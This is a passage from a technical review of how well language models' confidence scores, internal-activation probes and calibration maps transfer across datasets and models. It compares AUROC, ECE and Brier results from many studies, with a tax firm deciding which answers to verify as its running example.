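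Each model picked the option with the highest average log-probability per token, and then judged its choice as true or false. Phalod compared this self-verification score with two scores based on likelihood, one that averages over an option's tokens and one that adds them up. The table gives the results for Qwen-7B. (The summed likelihood sometimes picks a different answer, so its figures do not cover exactly the same outputs.)

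| Score | ARC-Challenge AUROC | ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | 0.555 | 0.166 | 0.593 | 0.123 |
| Summed likelihood | 0.753 | 0.155 | 0.742 | 0.252 |
| Self-verification | 0.886 | 0.239 | 0.667 | 0.351 |

On ARC-Challenge, self-verification ranked answers best but had the worst calibration. On TruthfulQA, it lost much of its ability to rank answers, and its calibration was even worse. A firm that tolerates a 10% error rate among accepted answers could use self-verification to accept 46% of answers on ARC-Challenge but only 0.3% on TruthfulQA. With summed likelihood, which needs no second pass, the firm could accept 33% and 12%, respectively.

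Other models behaved differently. Phi-2 stayed almost as well calibrated (ECE rose from 0.064 to 0.073), but its AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.608. TinyLlama, the smallest model, had an AUROC of 0.363 on TruthfulQA, so checking its lowest-scoring answers first would be worse than checking at random. Prompt wording also mattered more on TruthfulQA. Changing the first sentence of the verification prompt raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620 there, but changed it by only 0.005 on ARC-Challenge.

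Phalod suggests that a model may detect shaky reasoning more easily than a fluent falsehood, but calls this an interpretation. The two question sets differ in many ways, and the experiment can't separate the effects of those differences.

### Probes of internal activations

A probe is a small classifier fitted to a model's internal activations. If models represented correctness the same way on every subject, a probe fitted on trivia would also work on tax law.

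Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found that probes trained on trivia questions can also predict whether a model will answer correctly in some other subjects. They trained the probes on the activations of six open models, recorded after each model had read a TriviaQA question but before it began to answer. With Llama 3.3 70B, AUROC was 0.83 on other TriviaQA questions, 0.88 on which country a city is in, 0.77 on Olympic medals and 0.71 on birth years. On the grade-school word problems in GSM8K it was 0.50, no better than chance, and the best of the six models reached only 0.60. Arithmetic alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle, because the probes scored between 0.78 and 0.86 on questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?" Word problems may be harder to predict because they take several steps, and the model hasn't carried out any of them when the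 probe is applied.

But Azizian and colleagues read the activations at the end of the answer and still found poor transfer. They fitted probes on seven datasets and tested each probe on the other datasets. Probes transferred between general-knowledge datasets but not to or from biology and mathematics. Probes with more similar directions in activation space transferred better to each other's tasks, with a correlation of 0.59, but most pairs had directions with little similarity.

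Researchers disagree on whether more varied training data would fix this. When Azizian and colleagues fitted a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, performance still dropped substantially. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a better result from a similar test. Probes fitted on TruthfulQA alone had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other sets. Fitting on several datasets and testing on a held-out one raised the average for Qwen2-7B from 0.66 to 0.91, but barely helped the small and much older GPT-2. The held-out questions covered school science, common sense and fact-checking, which may be more alike than biology and algebra.

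*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that a probe trained on all the study's domains did well on each of them, so a shared direction exists. This is little help with an unforeseen task, since probes trained on other kinds of statement failed to detect sycophantic lies in the same study. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes on a model's early layers were nearly perfect on simple factual statements but reversed the ranking on the negated versions, rating almost every false statement above the true ones (AUROC close to 0).

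These studies report only ranking. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also measured calibration in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. They probed an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model at each intermediate answer and transferred the probes among three sets of math problems and a set of logic puzzles.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC | ECE | AUROC of a probe trained on the test task | ECE |
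|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| MATH | AIME | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Logic puzzles | AIME | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| GSM8K | Logic puzzles | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.07 |

Probes transferred between GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems easier than AIME, kept both their ranking and their calibration. On AIME, the probe trained on logic puzzles ranked answers as well as a probe trained on older AIME problems, but its scores were off by 0.31 on average. An accountant with a fixed number of checks could still use the ranking to choose which answers to check, but the scores were too inaccurate for a firm that uses a fixed threshold. On the logic puzzles, the probe trained on GSM8K was tolerably calibrated, but its ranking was close to chance. The AIME test has only 30 problems, so small differences in those rows mean little, but an increase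 in ECE from 0.10 to about 0.3 is not small.

### Why confidence does not follow accuracy

The best-supported explanation is that accuracy falls on harder questions but confidence doesn't fall with it. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested eleven models, mostly released in 2024 and 2025. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on difficult logic questions and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Psychologists have known of the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

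Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, in which only difficulty changes. The prompt gives a person's sex and current age. The model predicts their age at death and outputs the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability. For the one-year range, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%.

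Michael and colleagues define a question's difficulty d as one minus the success probability of the best possible guess. If a model always makes the best guess and always states the same confidence c, its overconfidence is c − (1 − d), which rises by one point for every point of difficulty. A slope of 1 for overconfidence against difficulty therefore means that confidence does not change with difficulty, and a slope of 0 means that confidence falls by one point for every point of difficulty. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for the other models.

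Finlay and colleagues' model with the correctness reward is an extreme case. Its ECE is almost exactly its error rate on all four question sets, as happens when a model states about 99% confidence in every answer. Its confidence did not fall as the questions got harder.

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can produce this kind of overconfidence, because the model is not penalised for being certain when it is wrong. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training with this reward raised accuracy on GPQA from 35.7% to 38.6% and ECE from 0.42 to 0.61. Training on human ratings, which may favour a confident tone, could have a similar effect. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which such training distorted models' probability estimates.

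Familiar wording may also raise confidence, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that, among the birth-year questions with the highest scores, the correct answers were about people as famous as Darwin and Einstein. The wrong answers included one for A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, that was off by ten years. A model can often answer correctly about a well-known name, but a checker that relies on this will sometimes give a wrong answer a high score. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained predictors that used only the question's text. These ranked TriviaQA questions about as well as the probes did, or better, but mostly did worse on other subjects. For one model, AUROC fell from 0.79 on TriviaQA to 0.34 on arithmetic.

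### Do stronger models solve the problem?

There is a reasonable case that models' calibration largely carries over to unfamiliar inputs. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private, so the questions could not have appeared in any model's training data. They covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen commercial models answered the questions and gave a percentage confidence for each answer.

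On ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Their ECEs were 0.069 and 0.086. The benchmark doesn't include AUROC, but comparing each model with a baseline that gives every answer the same confidence gives an idea of how informative the model's scores are. Opus was right 76% of the time, so stating 76% for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.182, much worse than its actual 0.103. Larger models also had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation, and GPT-5 did worst at its lowest reasoning effort setting.

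The mix of questions probably makes these results look better than they should. A model that recognises unknowable questions and assigns them 25% confidence can separate many of its wrong answers from its right ones, but telling a good tax answer from a bad one is harder. The models tended to assign 25% confidence to the unknowable questions even though they guessed right more often than that.

Newer models are not always better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent Google models in the test, had a Brier score of 0.367, worse than every model of the previous generation. It would have scored 0.247, which is far better, by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model than any of the fifteen tested, declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, gave more correct and more incorrect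 answers, and had a slightly lower net score. This result is about when the model chooses to answer, so it doesn't settle how good its confidence scores are, but one would not expect it if each release were better at recognising its own errors.

In Finlay and colleagues' experiments on SimpleQA, the 30-billion-parameter model was worse calibrated than the 7-billion one. Its ECE was higher before any confidence training (0.89 against 0.72), after training for correct answers alone (0.94 against 0.79) and after CALIBER (0.40 against 0.30). The two models have different designs, so size may not be the cause. Changing only the rewards lowered the larger model's ECE from 0.94 to 0.40. How a developer trained a model to state its confidence may therefore matter more than how capable the model is.

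People also give stronger models harder work. If a firm buys a better model because the old one failed on complicated estates, it will use the new model on those estates, where its accuracy may be no higher than the old model's was on simple ones. The slopes from LifeEval suggest that recent reasoning models would lower their confidence on the harder cases, at least where the difficulty is clear from the question. But on SimpleQA, where it is less obvious which facts a model lacks, even the version trained to be calibrated was far too confident.

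## Reusing a calibration map on another dataset or model

A calibration map is a function that turns raw confidence scores into better calibrated ones. Fitting one requires verified answers, so a firm whose questions or model have changed has a reason to keep its old map. The old map still works if, at each raw score, answers are correct as often in the new setting as in the old one. Otherwise, the damage depends on the type of map and how far it moves the scores.

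### Three maps and what they carry over

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both work on the log-odds of a score, logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)), and use the inverse function σ to get back to a probability:

Temperature scaling: g(s) = σ(logit(s) / T)

Platt scaling: g(s) = σ(a × logit(s) + b)

Isotonic regression has no fixed formula. It picks the step function g that best fits the labelled answers:

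Isotonic regression: minimise Σ (g(s_i) − y_i)², with g(s_i) ≤ g(s_j) whenever s_i < s_j

Temperature scaling can lower a confidence of 0.9 (a temperature of 2 turns it into 0.75), but never below 0.5, so it cannot correct a checker that is 90% confident in answers that are mostly wrong. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) gives an example, using Llama 3.2 3B's stated confidence on a set of factual questions. On held-out questions from the same set, temperature scaling reduced ECE only from 0.568 to 0.302, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.008.

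Because the map includes an offset b, fitting a and b by log loss makes the average corrected score equal the accuracy of the labelled answers. Isotonic regression has the same property. If accuracy drops on a new dataset or model but the raw scores don't change, the corrected scores from either map will still average the old accuracy.

Ma and colleagues fitted separate Platt maps to Llama 3.1 8B's P(True) scores on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and GSMHard (a harder set). The slopes were almost the same, 0.53 and 0.57, but the offsets were 0.48 and −1.74. A raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.84 with the GSM8K map and 0.38 with the GSMHard map. For all five models in the study, the offset was positive on GSM8K and negative on GSMHard.

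Platt scaling keeps the ranking of answers only if the slope is positive, as it was in all 22 pairings of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026). One of Ma and colleagues' fifteen fits had a slope of −0.30, which would reverse the ranking. The slope was probably negative because the model got 94% of those problems right, leaving few errors to fit. Isotonic regression can't reverse the ranking, but it overfits when the scores take few distinct values. For combined scores from several language-model judges, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found Platt scaling to be the most robust default.

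### From easy problems to hard ones

Ma and colleagues then applied maps fitted in one setting to another. The score was the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. They applied temperature scaling to each token's probabilities before averaging, so here it can push a score below 0.5. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 82% of GSM8K and 35% of GSMHard, and Qwen3 4B, which solved 94% and 70%. The table shows ECE on the problems to which they applied each map.

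| Map fitted on | Used on | No map | Isotonic | Temperature | Isotonic map fitted in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
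| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Llama's isotonic map from the easier problems (GSM8K) lowered ECE on the harder ones (GSMHard) by 0.209, but the map from the harder problems raised ECE on the easier ones by 0.189. If raw scores average n above the accuracy and a map lowers them by m, the average gap changes from n to |n − m|, which is an improvement only if m is less than 2n. On GSMHard, Llama's scores were about 0.62 too high, and the GSM8K map lowered them by about 0.21, which reduced the gap without closing it. On GSM8K, the scores were only 0.17 too high, and the GSMHard map lowered them by about 0.52, three times the gap. It is therefore fairly safe to reuse a weak correction for overconfidence where overconfidence is worse, but not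 a strong correction where it is milder.

Even the successful transfer left an ECE of 0.41, compared with 0.06 for a map fitted on GSMHard itself. A firm that saw only the improvement might wrongly conclude that the scores were now well calibrated.

Applying Qwen's GSM8K map to Llama's answers to the same problems gave the worst result, raising ECE by 0.458 with isotonic regression and by 0.658 with temperature scaling. Llama got 82% of the answers right, but these figures imply that the isotonic map gave its answers an average score of about 0.2, and the temperature map a score close to zero. Qwen's raw scores were nearly all 1.00, so a slightly lower score was probably rare and associated with wrong answers, but such scores were normal for Llama, whose raw scores averaged about 0.99.

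The improvements on GSMHard are also weak evidence that a map carries over, because nearly any map that lowers scores will reduce ECE on problems that a model mostly fails. Qwen's GSMHard temperature halved Llama's ECE there, to 0.30. It did this by giving Llama's answers scores of about 0.05, although 35% of them were right.

A small number of labels from the setting where the map would be used removed most of the calibration error. For Llama, about 50 verified answers were enough for a large improvement, and GSMHard needed fewer than the easier sets. Ma and colleagues explain that the easier sets need more because a small random sample from them contains few confident errors. At 94% accuracy, 50 answers include about three errors, while at 35% they include more than thirty. Ma and colleagues suggest choosing samples with more errors. A firm that does so would have to weight the answers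 back to their true proportions, or its map would underestimate how often answers are correct.

### Corrections that transfer in every direction

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with confidence that a model expresses in words, such as "probably". Three language models read each answer and estimated how confident it sounded. A Platt map corrected that estimate, and another model rewrote the answer with hedging phrases to match. Yeh and colleagues fitted the map on one of three question sets (MMLU, SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA) and used it on all three. Calibration error, averaged over five models, fell for every pair of fitting set and test set.

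The gains varied widely. The MMLU map reduced the error on TruthfulQA by 12%, compared with 40% for TruthfulQA's own map. On SQuAD, the TruthfulQA map reduced the error by 47%, slightly more than SQuAD's own map (43%). The models were overconfident on all three sets, by 0.05 on MMLU, 0.29 on SQuAD and 0.36 on TruthfulQA, so every map adjusted confidence in the right direction. Yeh and colleagues found that maps transferred best between sets with similar overconfidence.

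The earlier arithmetic implies that the strong TruthfulQA map should have overshot on MMLU, but the rewriting may have prevented this. When Yeh and colleagues measured confidence again in the rewritten text, it was less well calibrated than the corrected numbers, even where the map had been fitted on the same dataset. This suggests that the rewriting conveyed only part of the correction. A system that compares the corrected number with a threshold would apply the full correction, so it could still overshoot.

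### An audit of 1,176 transfers

A test on two models and two problem sets can show that a calibration map may fail to transfer, but not how often. Afrin and Shihab tested 13 checkers: eight language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, four with 7 to 9 billion, and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each checker received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and returned a number from 0 to 1. A firm checking new work has no reference answer, so checking would be harder.

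The eight domains included mathematics, code, reading comprehension and summaries, with 40 answers in each. A small Qwen model wrote the answers, and the eight smallest checkers also graded a second set written by a small Llama model. Each ordered pair of domains counts as one transfer, so there are 56 transfers for each of the 21 combinations of checker and generator, or 1,176 in all.

Afrin and Shihab split the answers in each domain into a set of 24 and a set of 16. They used the 24 to fit maps when the domain was the source and to test maps when it was the target. The 16 represented the labeled answers that a firm might buy in the new domain. They counted a transfer as harmful if the corrected scores had a worse Brier score on the target than the raw scores did, and the *harm rate* is the share of transfers that were harmful. The table covers the eight smallest checkers.

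| Map | Average change in Brier score | Harm rate | Harm rate, second generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, one source domain | −0.147 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Platt, one source domain | −0.052 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Isotonic, one source domain | −0.078 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Temperature, all seven other domains | −0.163 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Temperature, 16 target labels | −0.171 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Platt, 16 target labels | −0.136 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

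A calibration map fitted on 16 labels from the target domain did better than one fitted on 24 labels from another domain. Among the maps borrowed from another domain, those with no offset were much safer. In a fifth of the fits on source-domain labels, the Platt slope was almost zero, so the map gave every answer roughly the same confidence, equal to the source domain's accuracy.

Temperature scaling with 16 target labels reduced the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 obtained by assigning every answer a confidence of 0.5. Most of the gain could therefore have come from moving extremely confident scores towards the middle. That adjustment is worth making, but it gives little information about whether any particular answer is correct.

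This easy gain is smaller for better checkers. The four checkers with 7 to 9 billion parameters had a raw Brier score of 0.299, and a borrowed Platt map made them worse in 55% of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a raw score of 0.232. Borrowed Platt maps worsened its score by 0.052 on average, while maps fitted on 16 target labels improved it by the same amount, with no harmful transfers. That is only one checker, and Afrin and Shihab call the trend suggestive. But the trend fits the earlier arithmetic, because scores that need little correction are easy to overcorrect.

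Each test had so few answers that single transfers are noisy, and only the averages deserve much weight. When Afrin and Shihab repeated the analysis with ten random splits, temperature scaling on 16 target labels never had a harm rate above 0.16. The labels for two of the domains, summaries and TruthfulQA, came partly from word overlap with a reference and partly from a small model's judgement.

#### Does a change in accuracy give a warning?

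In the audit, the difference in accuracy between the old and new settings was a weak predictor of bad transfer. Its correlation with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and 0.09 on the second generator's answers. Measuring the difference on the same labels as the outcome would have raised the first correlation to 0.44, which could have made the difference wrongly look useful. For both generators, the Brier score of the raw scores on the 16 target labels was a better predictor of how well the corrected scores would do.

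The gap in accuracy is a weak signal of calibration error because scores can change along with accuracy. Calibration error is always at least the difference between accuracy and the average corrected score. If accuracy and the average corrected score both fall from 0.8 to 0.6, this minimum is zero. If accuracy falls to 0.6 but the average corrected score falls only to 0.75, the calibration error must be at least 0.15.

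Afrin and Shihab turned this minimum into a certificate of failure. They estimate it from labelled samples of both settings, subtract a margin for sampling error, and reject the map if the remainder exceeds a tolerance. With six candidate maps and 95% confidence, the margin for samples of n answers each is

6 × √(ln 560 / (2n)).

For n = 16 the margin is 2.7, and calibration error cannot exceed 1, so the certificate cannot reject any map. At n = 1,024 the margin is still 0.33, and in simulations with a tolerance of 0.10, the certificate rejected 13% of the failing maps. It made no false rejections, but passing does not show that a map works. Sixteen labels are better used to fit a new map.

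#### Do weights or label-shift corrections help?

Importance weighting gives the right map if each input's chance of a correct answer is the same in the source and the target, and the source covers the target. Afrin and Shihab first tested their version on shifts simulated from real checker scores, where they knew the truth. The table shows Brier scores on the target.

| Shift | Platt | Platt with estimated correction | Platt with true correction |
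|---|---|---|---|
| Strong covariate shift, with a pattern that Platt scaling cannot fit | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real change of domain | 0.362 | 0.362 | unknown |

The correction in the label-shift row adjusts for the new share of correct answers, and the corrections in the other rows use importance weights. Weighting helped when the shift was strong and the calibration map was too simple to account for it. It gave no benefit under mild shift and could not help under conditional shift.

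Importance weighting changed nothing on the real domains. A classifier using only the words in the questions could tell source from target almost perfectly, so the source had no examples resembling the target. After Afrin and Shihab capped the largest weights, all the weights were nearly equal, which gave an effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24. A firm that monitored only the effective sample size would think the overlap was excellent. The label-shift correction was harmful in 49% of real transfers on the first generator's answers and 59% on the second's.

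#### Better scores, worse decisions

A better Brier score did not guarantee better decisions either. Afrin and Shihab fitted a Platt map on the other domains and accepted answers with a corrected score of at least 0.5. The share accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average decision cost rose from 0.507 to 0.728. A firm that installs a new map should therefore recheck its threshold and review workload at the same time.

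### Choosing what to reject along with the map

A simple map may fit most outputs well and a minority badly. Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, train a second network, the selector, to reject a chosen share of outputs so that the map only has to fit the rest. The selector sees the classifier's internal features and gives each output i a weight w_i between 0 and 1. Training minimises

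Σ w_i × log loss_i / Σ w_i + λ(β − average w)²,

where the log loss comes from the corrected score, β is the share to accept and λ sets how strictly training enforces that share. Zollo and colleagues either fit the map first and then the selector, or train both together.

They tested this on two changes of setting, using 1,000 to 2,000 labels from the old setting. The tasks were identifying genetic treatments from images of cells in new laboratory batches and classifying photographs corrupted in various ways. The figures are averages over acceptance rates from 50% to 100%, except in the first two rows, where the system accepts everything.

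| Method | Cells: ECE | Accuracy | Photographs: ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 0.308 | 27% | 0.071 | 44% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 27% | 0.041 | 44% |
| Temperature, rejecting the least confident | 0.071 | 35% | 0.048 | 55% |
| Temperature first, then selector | 0.036 | 22% | 0.030 | 51% |
| Temperature and selector together | 0.039 | 22% | 0.026 | 50% |

The reused temperature accounted for most of the calibration improvement on the cell images, where the raw scores were far too high. Rejecting the least confident outputs raised accuracy but worsened calibration among the remaining outputs. The selector improved calibration on both tasks, but on the cell images it did so by rejecting predictions that were more often correct than the ones it kept.

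Selective recalibration's rejections are a poor guide to which outputs to verify, because an accountant who checked the rejected outputs would find fewer errors than by checking at random. The method suits a firm that needs calibrated probabilities for the answers it accepts, for example to estimate how many errors remain.

### How many labels to buy

The number of labels needed depends mainly on the calibration map. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, measured this for Laya, a small model that chooses from a list of options, after grouping questions by type and number of options. Laya was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 0.05 on those with three to five. These errors partly cancelled, so ECE over all questions was 0.073. Using a single temperature for all questions raised it to 0.173. Using a separate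 temperature for each group, fitted on only ten labels per group, lowered the average error across groups from 0.143 to 0.089.

| Verified answers from the new setting | What they were enough for |
|---|---|
| 10 per group | Temperature scaling close to its best (Khan and Misri) |
| 16 | Temperature scaling with a harm rate of 0.09 (Afrin and Shihab) |
| 20, 40 and 80 per group | Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression, respectively, about as good as temperature scaling (Khan and Misri) |
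| 50 | A large drop in ECE on math problems (Ma and colleagues) |
| 320 per group | Platt scaling better than the other maps (Khan and Misri) |

*BAS* (2026) likewise found that isotonic regression performed close to its best with 50 to 100 labels and clearly worse with 25 or fewer. It is sensible to start with temperature scaling, unless most of the confident answers are wrong, and switch to Platt scaling once there are a few dozen labels. Khan and Misri's answers and labels all came from language models, so their exact counts may not hold elsewhere.

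These counts are for average error, and setting a strict threshold requires larger ones. If 95% of the answers above a threshold are right, a random sample of 16 of them contains no errors 44% of the time.

Khan and Misri also found that separate temperatures helped less without labels from the new source. The temperatures improved 31 of 33 versions of the model when fitted and tested on random parts of the same pool, but only 21 when tested on a dataset left out of the fitting. Labels may also lose value over time. *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets* (2026) fitted maps for financial decisions on one year and used them on the next. All three types of map produced gains, but the gains were not statistically significant.

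Reweighting old labels is worth trying when the new questions are a different mix of familiar kinds and the answers to each kind are probably as reliable as before. The classifier that estimates the weights also shows quickly whether the old and new questions overlap enough. If it can tell them apart almost every time, reweighting won't help. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) describes another method that needs no new labels. It uses a few unlabelled questions of one kind to predict how accurate a model will be at each confidence level on that kind. The method beat existing recalibration methods in the paper's tests, but it works only for multiple-choice questions.

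A firm that can't buy labels and finds no overlap can still fit one temperature on all its older domains together. In Afrin and Shihab's audit, this came close to the result with 16 target labels, but the harm rate was about twice as high. For the tax firm, though, 50 new reviews cost only as much as two or three undetected errors, and the reviewers also correct any mistakes they find.

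## When the checking model did not write the answer

A firm can ask the generator to grade its own answers or use another model. An accountant who half remembers a rule can tell that the memory is faint, but a colleague who sees only the confident answer cannot. If a language model's internal activations carry similar information about its uncertainty, the generator should be the best judge of its own work. Researchers call such information *privileged* self-knowledge, meaning that the model can use it but an outside observer could not learn it from the model's past behaviour.

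### The case for self-knowledge

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The researchers fine-tuned one model to predict properties of its own outputs, such as whether its reply to a prompt would be an even number. They then fine-tuned a second model on the same kind and number of facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B had a 17% accuracy advantage over GPT-4o in predicting Llama's behaviour. If the training examples were the only source of knowledge, GPT-4o, the stronger model, should have done at least as well. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed to match, although that training included no facts about the new behaviour.

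*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own decisions helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even when those models were stronger.

The effect has limits. Before training, the models in *Looking Inward* predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common reply would, and even after training they could not predict long outputs such as stories. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the ability appeared only after special training, and its tests control for how similar two models' predictions are. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own and each other's behaviour, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

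Selective verification also requires a model to judge whether its answer is correct, which is a separate task from predicting what it will answer. A model may predict that it will state a tax allowance of 3,000 but have no information that the true figure is now 5,000.

### Does a model judge its own correctness better?

Xiao and colleagues tested the second task directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether each of the two models would answer MMLU exam questions correctly. One version of the checker received only the question, and the other also received the response. Accuracy in the table is the share of these predictions that were right.

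| Answers by | Checker | Accuracy, question only | AUROC | Accuracy, with response | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Llama | Qwen | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Qwen | Llama | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

Given only the question, the two checkers were about equally accurate at predicting whether Llama answered correctly (77.6% and 78.2%). These figures are weak evidence on their own because Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a checker that always predicted success would have done just as well. The checkers' AUROCs, which are more informative here, were also nearly equal.

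When the checkers saw the response, Qwen was much better than Llama at judging Llama's answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answered 83.5% of the questions correctly. If self-knowledge also mattered, Qwen's lead over Llama as a checker should be larger on Qwen's own answers. When the checkers saw only the question, Qwen's lead in AUROC was 0.031 on its own answers and 0.006 on Llama's, which is consistent with a small benefit from self-knowledge. When they also saw the response, the pattern reversed, with a lead of 0.054 on Qwen's answers and 0.087 on Llama's. Any advantage from self-knowledge is therefore small and inconsistent, and using a more capable checker can easily outweigh it.

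The same holds without any training. When five small models graded one another's answers, Qwen3-8B was best at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, regardless of which model wrote them. Its AUROC on Mistral-7B's answers was 0.844, compared with 0.633 when Mistral-7B graded its own.

These comparisons could still miss some self-knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) point out that models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so a sign that one model will succeed is also a sign that another will. They fitted probes to the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models read each question. On the full test sets, probes on another model's activations mostly predicted the generator's correctness as well as probes on the generator's own activations.

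Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the generator's own activations predicted better in all nine comparisons, by about 5%, but on maths problems they gave no advantage. A plausible reason is that a model starts to retrieve a fact while reading the question but starts the maths only afterwards.

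The result is good evidence that some model-specific information exists, but it probably overstates the practical gain. On the selected questions, the other model succeeds only when the generator fails, so anything that predicts the other model's success predicts the generator's failure instead of its success. These questions also made up only about a fifth of the factual sets, and a firm can't identify them before verifying the answers.

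### One checker for many generators

If outside checkers do as well as self-checkers, a single checker can learn from the records of many models. Xiao and colleagues trained such a checker, which they call a Generalized Correctness Model, by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on records from eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt included the name of the model that wrote the answer. For comparison, they trained eight separate checkers, each on one model's records.

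The general checker ranked answers better for all eight generators. Its average AUROC on MMLU was 0.866, compared with 0.825 for the separate checkers, and calibration error was about the same (0.024 and 0.026). It was also better at judging database queries that models wrote from plain-English requests. Some of the gain may come from the amount of data, because the general checker was trained on eight times as many records as each separate one. When Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds until more training stopped helping, the general checker's lead in AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's answers fell from 0.033 to 0.018.

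They then tested the general checker on two generators that were not in its training data, and on a new set of questions. The last four rows of the table cover Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA, judged by a checker trained only on MMLU.

| Tested on | Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, new generator | Its own P(True) | 0.042 | 0.643 |
| | Checker trained on its records | 0.026 | 0.853 |
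| | General checker | 0.017 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B, new generator | Its own P(True) | 0.074 | 0.861 |
| | Checker trained on its records | 0.022 | 0.876 |
| | General checker | 0.029 | 0.877 |
| TriviaQA, new questions | Llama's own P(True) | 0.155 | 0.839 |
| | Checker trained on TriviaQA records | 0.023 | 0.895 |
| | General checker | 0.105 | 0.896 |
| | General checker, recalibrated | 0.031 | 0.896 |

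The checker performed no worse on answers from new generators, at least for the kind of questions it had trained on. On new kinds of questions, its ranking was also no worse, but its calibration error rose from 0.023 on MMLU to 0.105. Recalibrating with 5% of the TriviaQA data removed most of that error. That is about 700 labels out of roughly 14,000, far more than the few dozen that simpler calibration maps needed in other experiments.

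Calibration also depended on how Xiao and colleagues trained the checker. In one test they varied the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update. The ECE was 0.146 with a batch size of 1, 0.025 with 16, and 0.102 with 128. The checker trained with a batch size of 1 was the most accurate, so a developer who chose the batch size by accuracy alone would have picked the worst-calibrated version.

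#### What the checker uses

Xiao and colleagues removed parts of the input to find out what the predictions rely on. The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to MMLU.

| The checker sees | Separate checker | General checker |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
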